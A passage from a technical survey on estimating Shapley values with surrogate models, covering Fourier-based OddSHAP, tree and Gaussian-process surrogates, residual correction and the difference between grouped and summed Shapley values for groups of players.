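In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) replaced the equal weights with the Shapley kernel. They proved that fitting the surrogate to all coalitions then gives the exact Shapley values for k = 1, 2 and 3, and conjectured that it does so for every k. *PolySHAP* proved the conjecture by showing that the k-additive surrogate and the polynomial with all terms up to size k describe the same functions, only with different coefficients.

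In tests with 9 to 14 players, surrogates with k = 1 or 2 converged slowly, and k = 3 was usually the best choice. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier attribute this to the limited flexibility of the smaller surrogates. Their procedure begins by evaluating all coalitions of 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1 players, which form complementary pairs. This pairing may be another reason, because adding pairwise terms to the surrogate leaves the shares unchanged on paired coalitions.

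They suggest choosing k by fitting several surrogates to the same sample and stopping when a larger k no longer improves the fit much. On paired samples, however, this rule can add terms that improve the fit without changing the shares. In the three-player game, for example, going from k = 1 to k = 2 reduces the total squared misfit from 87 to 1.5 but leaves every share the same.

### Why even orders add nothing

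Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that, with paired sampling, KernelSHAP gives the same shares as a polynomial with all pairwise terms fitted to the same sample. For example, fitting terms for A, B, C and AB to the pairs A/BC and C/AB gives coefficients of 4, 0.5, 1.5 and 9. Splitting the AB coefficient equally between A and B gives shares of 8.5, 5 and 1.5, the same as without the AB term. Mayer and Wüthrich's exactness result follows, because the polynomial with pairwise terms fits any pairwise game perfectly. The two methods give the same shares for all games, including those with interactions among more than two players.

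In experiments on paired samples, surrogates with terms up to size three also gave the same shares as surrogates with terms up to size four. PolySHAP conjectured that this match between sizes k and k + 1 holds for every odd k, but could not extend its proof, which relied on an explicit conversion between the two sets of coefficients.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues proved the general result by building the surrogate from Fourier terms instead. The Fourier term for a set T equals 1 if a coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the term's sign if T has an odd number of members and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so each term is entirely odd or entirely even. Going from an odd k to k + 1 adds only even terms, which paired regression fits separately from the odd ones, so the shares cannot change.

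If β_T is the coefficient of the Fourier term for T, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the three-player game, the Fourier coefficients for A, B and C are −3.875, −2.875 and −0.375, and the coefficient for ABC is −0.375. The single-player terms give the Banzhaf values, 7.75, 5.75 and 0.75. The ABC term adds 0.25 to each, which gives the Shapley values, 8, 6 and 1. The other four terms, for the empty set and the three pairs, do not affect the Shapley values.

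### Selecting the odd terms

OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on this result, keeps only odd Fourier terms. Ordinary interaction terms are less suitable, because a term for ABC has both an odd and an even part. But the odd Fourier terms are still too numerous to fit them all. With 50 players, there are 19,600 for triples alone. OddSHAP uses a tree model to choose among them:

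1. Draw a budget of m coalitions in complementary pairs, with every coalition size equally likely.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to their worths.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and select the odd interactions with the largest coefficients. By default, the total number of terms is about m/10, including one for each player.
4. Discard the trees' coefficients and fit the selected terms again by constrained regression with kernel weights. Each pair supplies one target, the odd part of its worth.
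5. Calculate the Shapley values from the new coefficients.

The refit makes OddSHAP consistent. The projection argument for PolySHAP also applies to Fourier terms, as long as every single-player term is included. The trees therefore affect which interactions the regression can represent, but a poor selection does not cause misspecification bias in the regression.

Missing a term can still reduce accuracy when the budget is limited. Suppose 47 players who contribute nothing join the three-player game. The odd part of the game then has one interaction, ABC. With that term in the regression, 50 suitable pairs determine all the coefficients exactly. Without it, the regression cannot fit the interaction, and the resulting error can spread to all 50 players. At a budget of 510, OddSHAP's default settings allow exactly one interaction, so the result depends on whether the trees rank ABC first.

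This selection depends on the depth of the trees and the number of terms kept. Trees that test at most two players along any path cannot represent a three-player interaction, so they cannot find ABC. In the tests, limiting the trees to fewer than five levels reduced accuracy, while going beyond the default of ten made little difference. Keeping more terms lowers the risk of missing an important one, but allowing one term for every two evaluations caused overfitting. Extra terms also increase the running time, which already grows with the cube of the budget under the default rule. The method's designers recommend capping the number of terms for large budgets.

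Pairing is especially important for a surrogate with only odd terms, because unpaired samples still contain the even part of the game, which the surrogate cannot fit. Odd terms with unpaired samples were the least accurate combination in the tests.

Other methods restrict the surrogate differently. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared OddSHAP with a fixed design that also uses only the odd part but assumes no interactions among five or more players. The assumption worked well for tree-based models and badly for neural networks, which had substantial interactions of that size. *ShapleyOG* (2026) instead fits the odd part alone with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also provides uncertainty estimates.

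OddSHAP's consistency does not guarantee accurate estimates when the budget is very small. If m is less than 10n (fewer than 500 evaluations for 50 players), the method skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the tree model. If the trees missed or misjudged an interaction, the resulting error in the shares is not corrected.

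## Flexible surrogates and the correction of their bias

A regression that uses the Shapley kernel and the efficiency constraint returns the exact Shapley values once its sample includes every coalition, even if the surrogate fits badly. Tree ensembles and other flexible functions can fit the worths of a game more closely than a polynomial can, but their usual fitting procedures don't provide this guarantee. OddSHAP avoids the problem by using its trees only to select terms. Other methods compute the Shapley values from the flexible function itself, then either correct them or leave the error uncorrected.

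These methods fit a function f to the worths of m sampled coalitions and then compute the Shapley values of f exactly, which takes no further evaluations of v. The function has to be learnable from the available budget, and its Shapley values have to be easy to compute, but Liu and colleagues point out that it does not have to be a correct model of the game.

Many good predictors are unsuitable as surrogates because their Shapley values are hard to compute. Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020), in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions*, predicted the scores of simulated teams of three drawn from 36 agents. A neural network designed for sets had a mean squared error of 0.042 on unseen teams, compared with 0.07 for a surrogate with terms for single agents and pairs. But computing the network's exact Shapley values would take 2^36 (about 69 billion) evaluations,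 while the simpler surrogate's Shapley values are weighted sums of its coefficients.

### Why trees allow exact Shapley values

Here a decision tree takes a coalition as input. Each branching point tests whether one player is present, and each leaf holds a predicted worth c. Each leaf also has two sets of players, R and L, and a coalition reaches the leaf if it contains every player in R and none in L. The tree is therefore a sum of simple games, one per leaf. In each game, the coalitions that reach the leaf are worth c and all others are worth 0.

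We can find the Shapley values of a leaf's game from the joining orders. Players outside R and L never change its worth. The worth rises from 0 to c when the last member of R joins, provided that no member of L is present yet, and it falls back to 0 when the first member of L joins. With r players in R and l in L, the shares are

$$\frac{c\,(r-1)!\,l!}{(r+l)!}\ \text{ for each member of }R,\qquad -\frac{c\,r!\,(l-1)!}{(r+l)!}\ \text{ for each member of }L$$

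Suppose a tree for the three-player game tests only for A and B. Fitted to all eight coalitions, it predicts the average worth in each leaf, which is 13.5 for AB and ABC. By linearity, the leaves' shares add up to the tree's Shapley values:

| Leaf | Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B without A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A without B | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| A and B | 13.5 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0 |
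| Sum | | 7.75 | 5.75 | 0 |

The true values are 8, 6 and 1. The tree's shares also sum to 13.5 instead of 15, because they satisfy efficiency for the tree and not for v. If the last leaf also tests for C, the tree matches the game and the same calculation gives 8, 6 and 1.

Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost add up the outputs of many trees, so their Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a large class of interaction measures. The running time for each quantity is proportional to the size of the trees, regardless of their depth. The calculation can ignore players outside R and L because adding null players to a game does not change the other players' Shapley or Banzhaf values. Some other weightings lack this property, and *Regression-adjusted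 Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* gives a version of the calculation that works for them.

### Fourier series, tensor networks and Gaussian processes

ProxySPEX also begins with boosted trees, but it converts them into a Fourier series, keeps the largest terms, and computes the shares from this truncated copy of the surrogate. Thies and colleagues note that the computation needed for the conversion can grow as 4^d with the depth d of the trees, which forces the method to discard terms.

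A tensor network stores an approximate table of all 2^n worths as a product of small arrays, one per player. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule, as the players, and connects their arrays only along the graph's edges. This assumes that distant atoms interact mainly through the atoms between them. If many distant atoms interact directly, the arrays have to be larger, and fitting them takes more evaluations.

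To extract the shares, Heidari and Rabusseau let every player be present independently with probability t. Player i's expected marginal contribution, g_i(t), is then a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, and the Shapley value is its average over t from 0 to 1. For A in the three-player game,

$$g_A(t)=4(1-t)^2+(10+4)\,t(1-t)+13t^2=4+6t+3t^2$$

The average is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The polynomial's values at three points t determine it, and with n players, n points are enough. A tensor network can compute g_i(t) without listing the coalitions, so this step needs no sampling and is exact for the surrogate.

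A Gaussian process treats the unknown worths as jointly normal random variables, which are more correlated when their coalitions have more members in common. Given the worths evaluated so far, it gives an expected worth and an uncertainty for every other coalition. Since the shares are weighted sums of worths, they are jointly normal too, and their means and covariances have exact formulas. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a process that passes exactly through every evaluated worth. The surrogate therefore equals v once every coalition has been evaluated, which makes the estimate consistent without any correction.

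### How misfit becomes misattribution

Let d = f − v be the surrogate's error on each coalition. By linearity, the error in the shares is the Shapley value of d. If the surrogate is within e of v on every coalition, then

$$|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(v)|=\Bigl|\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p(S)\,[d(S\cup\{i\})-d(S)]\Bigr|\le\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p(S)\,(e+e)=2e$$

where p(S) is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. The error reaches 2e if the surrogate is e too high on every coalition that contains i and e too low on all the others. Requiring it to match the empty and full coalitions lowers the limit only slightly, to 2e(1 − 1/n).

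The tree that ignores C is off by at most 1.5 on any coalition, so the bound allows errors of up to 3. The actual errors are 0.25 for A and B and 1 for C. In larger games, the bound can be too loose to be useful even when the fit looks excellent. If 50 players share 100 and the surrogate is within 1 of every coalition's worth, the bound allows an error of 2 per player, which equals the average share.

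Finding e would require evaluating every coalition. What one can estimate from a test sample is an average error, and Yan and colleagues give two bounds in terms of averages. The worst-case bound is

$$\sum_i[\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(v)]^2\le\frac{2}{n}\sum_{S}d(S)^2$$

The sum on the right has 2^n terms, so even a small average error makes it very large. The bound is tight, but its worst case is a surrogate that overstates the full coalition, understates the empty one by the same amount, and is right everywhere else. Two evaluations are enough to rule this case out. If the surrogate matches the game on both coalitions, the factor 2/n falls to about 2/n² in large games, or from 0.04 to 0.00085 with 50 players.

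The other bound assumes that no pattern of errors is much more likely than another. If all patterns with the same total squared error are equally likely, the expected squared errors in the shares sum to at most 6/n times the mean squared error per coalition. With 50 players and a mean squared error of 1, the typical error in a share is then at most about 0.05. The error is small because each share averages over many coalitions, whose errors mostly cancel. If the patterns are not equally likely, the bound is multiplied by the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest.

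Real surrogates tend to err in particular patterns. A tree algorithm with a limited number of branches tests first for the players who matter most and may never test for the weaker ones. The tree in the example explains 98 per cent of the variance in the worths but gives C a share of zero. Its errors on AB and ABC have opposite signs, so they reinforce each other in C's share.

In a larger game, the error can be almost impossible to detect by uniform sampling. Suppose one of 50 players adds 10 to every coalition of fewer than five others and nothing to larger ones. This player's Shapley value is 1, because in a random ordering the number of players before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. But only about one coalition in five billion includes the extra 10. A surrogate that ignores the player but is otherwise perfect has a mean squared error of 0.00000002, and a test on uniformly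 drawn coalitions would almost certainly find no error. If the test instead draws every size from 1 to 49 equally often, about 6 coalitions in 1,000 include the extra 10. A test of fit should therefore weight coalition sizes as the Shapley value does.

Data from existing teams may also fit more than one surrogate equally well. Yan and colleagues prove that identifying a surrogate with terms for up to k players can require data on teams of at least k different sizes. Suppose we know only the values of the pairs in the three-player game, which are 12, 4 and 2. An additive surrogate with amounts 7, 5 and −3 fits them exactly. So does a surrogate with no single-player terms and pair terms of 12, 4 and 2, whose Shapley values are 8, 7 and 3. Yan and colleagues faced this problem with data from 7,380 professional basketball games, where every starting line-up has five players. They used a penalty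 on large coefficients to choose among the surrogates that fit equally well. The resulting shares were strongly related to salaries and to two standard measures of player value, but they depended partly on the penalty.

Heidari and Rabusseau found that the share of variance explained on unseen coalitions was a good guide to the accuracy of their Shapley values. They measured accuracy by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their scale. On small molecules, the similarity exceeded 0.99. This suggests that the overall pattern is right, but the values for individual players can still be off. For example, the estimates 7, 5 and 0 have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the true values 8, 6 and 1.

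### Correcting the residual

Linearity also provides a way to remove the surrogate's error:

$$\phi(v)=\phi(f)+\phi(v-f)$$

The earlier surrogate f, which has no ABC term and gives Shapley values of 7, 5 and 0, is wrong only about ABC. The residual game v − f is therefore worth 3 for ABC and 0 for every other coalition, so its Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1. Adding these to the surrogate's values gives 8, 6 and 1.

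Computing the residual's Shapley values exactly would again take 2^n evaluations, so in practice one estimates them from a sample. One method, called maximum sample reuse, uses each sampled worth for all players at once. It starts from a form of the Shapley value that lists worths instead of marginal contributions:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S}a_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad a_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}&\text{if }i\in S\\[2ex]-\dfrac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}&\text{if }i\notin S\end{cases}$$

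where s is the size of S. If the method draws coalitions S_1 to S_m independently with probabilities q(S), the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{a_i(S_j)}{q(S_j)}\bigl[v(S_j)-f(S_j)\bigr]$$

This estimator is unbiased for any surrogate f that does not depend on the sample, however badly f fits, but a poor fit increases its variance.

Suppose we draw from the eight coalitions of the example with equal probability. Seven have no residual and leave the estimate at 7, 5 and 0. The eighth, ABC, adds 8 to each player's estimate, giving 15, 13 and 8. The average over the eight is 8, 6 and 1. The variance of A's estimate from one draw is 7, compared with about 190 if we use no surrogate and estimate the shares directly from the worths. A bad enough surrogate would raise the variance instead. For example, if f were −v, the residual would be twice as large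 as the original game.

If we evaluate the empty and full coalitions and count their residuals exactly, the correction also restores efficiency. The residual of any other coalition raises its members' shares and lowers the other players' shares by the same total, so it doesn't change their sum. Dividing the shortfall equally among the players would also correct the sum, but not the individual shares. It would turn the tree's shares of 7.75, 5.75 and 0 into 8.25, 6.25 and 0.5.

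Liu and colleagues show that many older estimators behave in large samples as if they used this correction with a hidden surrogate. The hidden surrogate is zero for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which helps explain that method's high variance. For methods that solve a regression, it comes from the regression's fit. Their method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to learn a first surrogate and find where its residuals are large, then draws more coalitions from those areas.

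The correction can remove only the difference between f and the sampled worths. If these worths come from a stand-in game, as in SurrogateSHAP, the difference between that game and the original remains.

### RegressionMSR and separate folds

In practice, f depends on the sample, because the fit and the correction must draw their data from the same limited budget. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* introduced RegressionMSR, which has two versions that handle this differently. The simpler one fits f to all m coalitions and estimates the residual from the same m. It is consistent, because the two terms sum to φ(v) for any f once the sample includes every coalition. But it is biased at smaller budgets, because a fitted tree model is usually closer to v on the coalitions it was trained on than on the rest. The measured residuals are then too small, and the estimate stays too close to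 φ(f).

The three-player game is an extreme case. If we fit terms for single players and pairs to the six coalitions of one or two players, all six residuals are zero, so a correction based on these coalitions leaves the shares at 7, 5 and 0. The missing 3 shows up only in ABC, which the fit did not use.

The other version uses cross-fitting, which keeps the two uses of the data apart:

1. Draw m coalitions and divide them into k parts, called folds.
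2. For each fold, fit a surrogate to the coalitions in the other k − 1 folds.
3. Compute the surrogate's Shapley values exactly.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of its residual from the fold it has not seen, and add them.
5. Average the k sets of shares.

Each surrogate is fixed before its correction begins, so each corrected estimate is unbiased, as is their average. Every coalition still contributes to both fitting and correction, but never to both for the same surrogate.

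When each coalition is drawn at most once, the surrogate has never trained on the held-out coalitions, so its residuals tend to be larger there. Treating these coalitions as typical of all coalitions would make the correction too large. RegressionMSR therefore counts each training residual once and uses the held-out residuals to represent only the coalitions outside the training set. Ten players, for example, form 45 pairs. If the sample contains 20 of them and a fold holds out two, the 18 training pairs count once each, and the two held-out pairs represent the other 27, with a weight of 13.5 each.

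The experiments used ten folds and a budget of 40 evaluations per player. They compared separate folds with reused samples over 112 combinations of a dataset and a weighting, including Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley weights. With trees, separate folds were more accurate in 90 of these combinations, and reusing the samples typically made the error 1.8 times as large. For the Shapley value alone, reusing the samples also about doubled the average error, in both small and large games.

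Using separate folds takes 2.6 to 9.9 times as long as reusing the samples, because it trains ten models instead of one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* recommends reusing the samples when running time matters most, and separate folds otherwise. The time spent fitting ten tree ensembles hardly matters if each evaluation of v requires retraining a large model, but it matters much more if an evaluation is a single fast prediction.

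With linear surrogates, separate folds were more accurate in only 53 of the 112 cases, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either version. For the Shapley value, the version that reuses its samples is identical to Leverage SHAP. The regression balances the weighted misfits across players, which is equivalent to making the estimated Shapley values of the residual zero, so the correction is zero. Using separate folds therefore makes Leverage SHAP unbiased. This raised its average error over eight datasets by 17 per cent, which is small compared with the extra variance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP.

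Because trees need enough data to learn from, RegressionMSR with trees was less accurate than KernelSHAP at very small budgets, but it became more accurate than KernelSHAP as the budget grew. The theoretical guarantee reflects this, because it limits the squared error to a multiple of the surrogate's weighted squared residuals. For a fixed number of folds, the budget needed for a given multiple grows in proportion to n.

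### When the correction does more harm than good

The correction improves an estimate only if the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. In the three-player game, the uncorrected shares of 7, 5 and 0 have squared errors that sum to 3. Correcting them with m uniform draws gives variances that sum to 21/m, so the correction lowers the total expected squared error only with more than seven draws.

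Thies and colleagues studied this trade-off with ProxySHAP, a method that fits boosted trees and makes the correction optional. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction reliably improved the Shapley values of single players. Results were less favourable for the Shapley interaction index, which measures the joint effect of two or more players. For A and B in the example, the joint effect is 12 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 6 without C and 15 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 9 with C, and the index is the average, 7.5. An interaction of k players combines 2^k worths in this way, so the bound of 2e for single players becomes 2^k e.

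The variance of the correction also grows with k. If the method draws all coalition sizes equally often, the upper bound on the variance is of order

$$\frac{M^2\log n}{m}\ \text{ for single players,}\qquad\frac{M^2\,n^{k-1}}{m}\ \text{ for interactions of }k\ge2\text{ players}$$

where M is the largest absolute residual. With 50 players, log n is about 4, while n^(k−1) is 50 for pairs and 2,500 for triples. In the experiments, correcting pairwise interactions helped in small and medium-sized games, but the benefit shrank as the number of players grew. For larger interactions, the correction could increase the error even in medium-sized games with large budgets.

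Thies and colleagues suggest using the correction mainly in games with fewer than 30 players, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). This advice rests mostly on their experiments, because their bound assumes a surrogate that does not depend on the sample, whereas ProxySHAP uses the same samples to fit the surrogate and to correct its bias. The advice also concerns interactions, so it is no reason to skip the correction for ordinary Shapley values in larger games.

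The correction also takes more computation. A tree assigns an interaction only to players who appear together on a path from the root to a leaf, so most interactions are exactly zero, but the estimated residual is generally nonzero for all of them. In a test with about 60 to 72 players on a model that matches images with text, the corrected version took about ten times as long and gave no better results.

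### Methods that accept the bias

ProxySPEX makes no correction, so evaluating more coalitions cannot remove the error from the terms it discards. Heidari and Rabusseau describe it as using a residual correction, but *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* calls it neither consistent nor unbiased, and Thies and colleagues agree that it returns the surrogate's values. Its results are consistent with the lack of a correction. It was more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five evaluations per player, where variance matters most, and less accurate at larger budgets.

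Rundel and colleagues accept bias for a different reason. Their method, ShaplEIG, is for games so demanding to evaluate that only a few hundred evaluations are possible, and it chooses each coalition using the earlier results. The "EIG" stands for expected information gain, because at every step the method picks the coalition whose worth should, according to its Gaussian process, most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together.

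One of their examples has three players. The first two are worth 1 each and produce another 1 together, while the third adds only 0.01. The method starts with the worths of the single players and the full coalition, then chooses one pair to evaluate. The starting worths indicate that the third player hardly matters, so the method assigns a correlation of 0.94 to coalitions that differ only in that player, compared with 0.22 for coalitions that differ only in the first. It then selects the first two players, which reveals their interaction and reduces the mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.000005. Either of the other pairs would have left an error about 160 times as large. A sampler based only on coalition size would choose each pair equally often.

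Rundel and colleagues attribute the bias of ShaplEIG to this selective sampling. But a Gaussian process would generally be biased even with randomly drawn coalitions, because it fills in the missing worths from its prior assumptions. If it assumed that every worth has a mean of zero and that no coalition is informative about another, it would enter zero for each unevaluated coalition, like the crude method described earlier, and would have the same bias toward equal shares. More realistic correlations reduce this bias but do not guarantee that it disappears before the method has evaluated every coalition.

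The total error can still be much lower. In 15 games with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG had the best overall accuracy, and only RegressionMSR sometimes came close. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain worth, a common rule in other applications, often did worse than random selection. A very uncertain worth may have little effect on the shares.

Most of the added computation comes from refitting the Gaussian process after new evaluations. A refit took up to about two minutes in games with 16 or fewer players, and up to about 25 minutes in games with up to 100. The method therefore makes sense only when evaluating v is slow. Rundel and colleagues mention that the bias caused by selective sampling could be removed by choosing coalitions at random, with probabilities based on their expected information, and reweighting the results. They leave this for future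 work.

Another approach, of which FastSHAP (Jethani and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example, trains a neural network to output the shares directly. Each input to the model being explained defines its own game, and FastSHAP trains one network on many of these games. The training minimises the same kernel-weighted misfit as KernelSHAP, so it does not require known Shapley values. The trained network produces all the shares for a new input in a single pass, without sampling coalitions. This is useful for explaining thousands of similar inputs, since one training run serves them all. But the network's error on a particular input does not shrink without further training or evaluating coalitions for that input. FastSHAP can make the shares sum to the right total by dividing any shortfall equally among the players, but this leaves errors in the differences between their shares. Treating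 the network's shares as an additive surrogate and estimating the Shapley values of the residual can correct these errors too, but this again requires a sample of coalitions for each input.

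## Treating groups of players as single players

The methods so far keep all n players and save on the number of coalitions they evaluate. Grouping reduces the number of players instead. If every player belongs to exactly one group, each group can act as a single player in a smaller game, called the quotient game. A set of groups H is worth whatever v assigns to all their members together:

$$v^{\mathcal P}(H)=v\Bigl(\bigcup_{G\in H}G\Bigr)$$

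where 𝒫 is the partition of the players into groups. No coalition in this game contains only part of a group, so most of the worths in v never enter the calculation.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) gives the example of 50 features in 5 groups. The quotient game has 2^5 = 32 coalitions, while the original has 2^50, or about 10^15. At one minute per evaluation, the quotient game takes half an hour and the original two billion years. The paper also applies the method to a car insurance claims model with 23 features in three groups: personal information, driving record and car. Explaining a prediction exactly at the group level then takes only eight coalitions. If a partition still leaves too many groups, one can apply any of the earlier estimators to the quotient game.

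### Two values for the same group

Suppose B and C form a group in the three-player game. The quotient game has two players, A and BC, worth 4 and 2 alone and 15 together. A adds 4 when joining first and 13 when joining second, so A gets 8.5. BC adds 2 or 11 and gets 6.5. In the original game, B gets 6 and C gets 1, for a total of 7, so merging them moves 0.5 to A.

A group therefore has a grouped value, here 6.5, and a summed value, which is the total of its members' Shapley values, here 7. Both are exact, and both satisfy efficiency, since 8.5 + 6.5 and 8 + 7 each equal 15. They differ because grouping changes the quantity being computed. Dividing the 6.5 between B and C requires a further rule, such as the Owen value.

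The interaction terms show where the 0.5 comes from. In the quotient game, a term Δ(T) counts exactly when every group with a member in T is present. The groups that T touches therefore split its term equally, whereas in the original game its members do. If T touches g(T) groups, each of them receives Δ(T)/g(T), and adding up the differences for group G gives

$$\phi_G(v^{\mathcal P})-\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\emptyset}\Delta(T)\left(\frac{1}{g(T)}-\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\right)$$

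In the example, when B and C are grouped, the term of 3 for ABC is split between two players instead of three, so BC gets 1.5 instead of 2. The term of 6 for A and B gives each side 3 whether or not B and C are grouped.

### When the gap vanishes

An interaction causes no gap if all its players are in one group, or if every group it involves contains the same number of them. Interactions between two players always meet one of these conditions, so a gap can come only from interactions among three or more players that the partition splits unevenly. The gap also depends only on the odd part of the game. The even part contributes nothing to either value, because the complement of a union of groups is also a union of groups.

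Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, also found that interactions within a group and two-way interactions between groups cancel. "Two-way" has to mean two players here, because ABC involves only two groups and still causes a gap. They suggest using the gap to measure the higher-order interactions that a model has learned across groups. A large gap proves that such interactions exist, but a small one doesn't rule them out, because a four-player interaction that the partition splits two and two leaves no gap, and the gaps from positive and negative terms can cancel.

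### Who gains from a merger

When a term is positive, groups with more than an equal share of its members lose and groups with fewer gain. The simplest case is a single merger that leaves everyone else separate. If the merged group contains k of the t members of T, the term changes its total by

$$-\frac{(k-1)(t-k)}{t\,(t-k+1)}\,\Delta(T)$$

This is zero or negative when Δ(T) is positive. Players who merge therefore lose from positive interactions that two or more of them share with outsiders, and gain from negative ones.

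Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, give one example where merging raises two players' combined Shapley value and one where it lowers it. In the first, coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Two players get 2.25 each, or 4.5 in total, but they get 4.67 if they merge, because the four-player interaction term is −1. In the second, each of three players is worth 1 alone, each pair is worth 2, and all three together are worth more than 3. If all three together are worth 9, two players get 6 in total separately and 5 if they merge.

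Whether players gain or lose by merging depends on how outsiders affect the interaction between them. How well they work together makes no difference, because their own interaction lies within the group. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) cites a result by Segal that two players lose by merging if the presence of others strengthens the interaction between them. In the three-player game, the joint effect of A and B is 6 without C and 9 with C, and merging reduces their total from 14 to 13.5.

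### The groupShapley simulations

Jullum and colleagues prove that the grouped and summed values are equal if the model is additive across groups and the groups are statistically independent. A model is additive across groups when it is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group. Under these conditions, a coalition's worth is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, with no interactions between groups.

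Under these conditions, each feature's Shapley value can also be computed within its own group. Computing exact individual values for fifty features in five groups of ten would take about 5,100 evaluations. But both conditions rarely hold in practice, as Jullum and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The second condition matters because a coalition's worth in their game is the expected prediction given the features it contains. Dependent features can therefore interact in v even if they don't interact in the model. Suppose a model adds up three jointly normal features with mean 0 and variance 1, all equal to 1 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, a coalition's worth is the number of features it contains. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, knowing one feature raises the expected values of the other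 two to 0.5. One feature is then worth 2, two are worth 2.67 and all three are worth 3. The three-player interaction term is 1, so two features treated as a single player get 1.83, while their separate Shapley values add up to 2.

Jullum and colleagues measured how large the gap becomes by simulating ten normally distributed features, with correlations between 0 and 0.9. They divided the features into three groups (of four, four and two) or five pairs. They used a linear and a non-linear model, each in three versions: without interactions, with interactions inside groups, and with interactions across groups. All interactions were between two features. They then calculated the average absolute difference between the grouped and summed values over 100 test cases.

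Most of the results fit the formula. In the linear model, interactions across groups did not by themselves create a gap, but stronger correlations did. In another test, the gap stayed small when the correlation between groups was low, even though features within each group had a correlation of 0.87. The gap also tended to be larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest this is because larger groups add more variance to the summed values. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that the three-group partition splits 80 of the 120 possible sets of three features unevenly, while the partition into five pairs splits only 40 that way.

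The non-linear model with interactions across groups had a large gap even when the features were independent, though it should have had none. Its interactions have the form ab + ab² + a²b, where a and b are two features. When features are independent, averaging over the absent ones cannot create an interaction among three players. Every term in v therefore involves at most two players, so the true gap is zero, as in the linear model.

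Random error is unlikely to explain this gap. Jullum and colleagues estimated the worths by Monte Carlo integration with 1,000 draws, which they cite as the reason the measured gap is never exactly zero. But they scaled every model's predictions to a standard deviation of 1, so the error in a typical worth should be at most about 0.03. The version with the same kind of interactions inside groups also used 1,000 draws and showed no comparable gap. A discrepancy between the two calculations seems more plausible. Either way, the result is not evidence that pairwise interactions between independent features make the two values differ.

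### A different question or a distorted answer

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed value, since it takes longer to compute and is not a proper Shapley value for groups. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) traces the grouped value to a 1989 paper by Gul and shows that it is the only rule that satisfies the usual axioms when they are applied to groups. The summed value can violate symmetry between groups. For example, in a game where only ABC is worth anything, A and BC contribute equally in the quotient game, but the summed value gives BC twice as much as A.

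Whether that is unfair depends on whether a group counts as one participant or several. Suppose a project worth 100 needs all 100 of its players to produce anything, and 91 of them form a group while nine stay separate. The group's summed value is then 91, and its grouped value is 10.

Flores and colleagues show that this kind of game distinguishes the two rules. They characterise the grouped value of a single merged group by four axioms. Under one of them, when all n players are indispensable, a group of c players receives 1/(n − c + 1) of the worth, as if it sent one representative. Replacing this fraction with c/n and keeping the other three axioms gives the summed value. The first fraction suits a vote that requires unanimity, where a party with 91 seats has no more blocking power than an independent member, while the second suits payment for work if each of the 91 did as much as anyone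 else.

The grouped value also suits a decision-maker who controls a whole group. Flores and colleagues describe police who want to neutralise a few members of a terrorist network. The police need the value of the set as a unit, because the members with the highest individual values may not form the best set.

Another argument for the grouped value is that the way a group is divided into members can be arbitrary. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) considers a credit model that uses income and two counts of late payments. One lender might count payments up to three months late and payments more than three months late, while another might count all late payments and those more than three months late. The information is the same, but the summed value of the two counts can change. Suppose a customer has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. With the first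 coding, one count contributes nothing and the other shares the credit equally with income, so the counts receive half the credit. With the second coding, both counts are 40, and income or either count alone is enough to produce the full prediction, so the counts together receive two thirds. Their grouped value is one half with either coding.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, take the opposite view for groups of training data. They add an axiom called faithfulness, which says that a group's value must not depend on how the other players are grouped. Only the summed value satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, linearity, and versions of the symmetry and null-player axioms defined on individual members. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) also singles out the summed value, using an axiom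 of proportionality.

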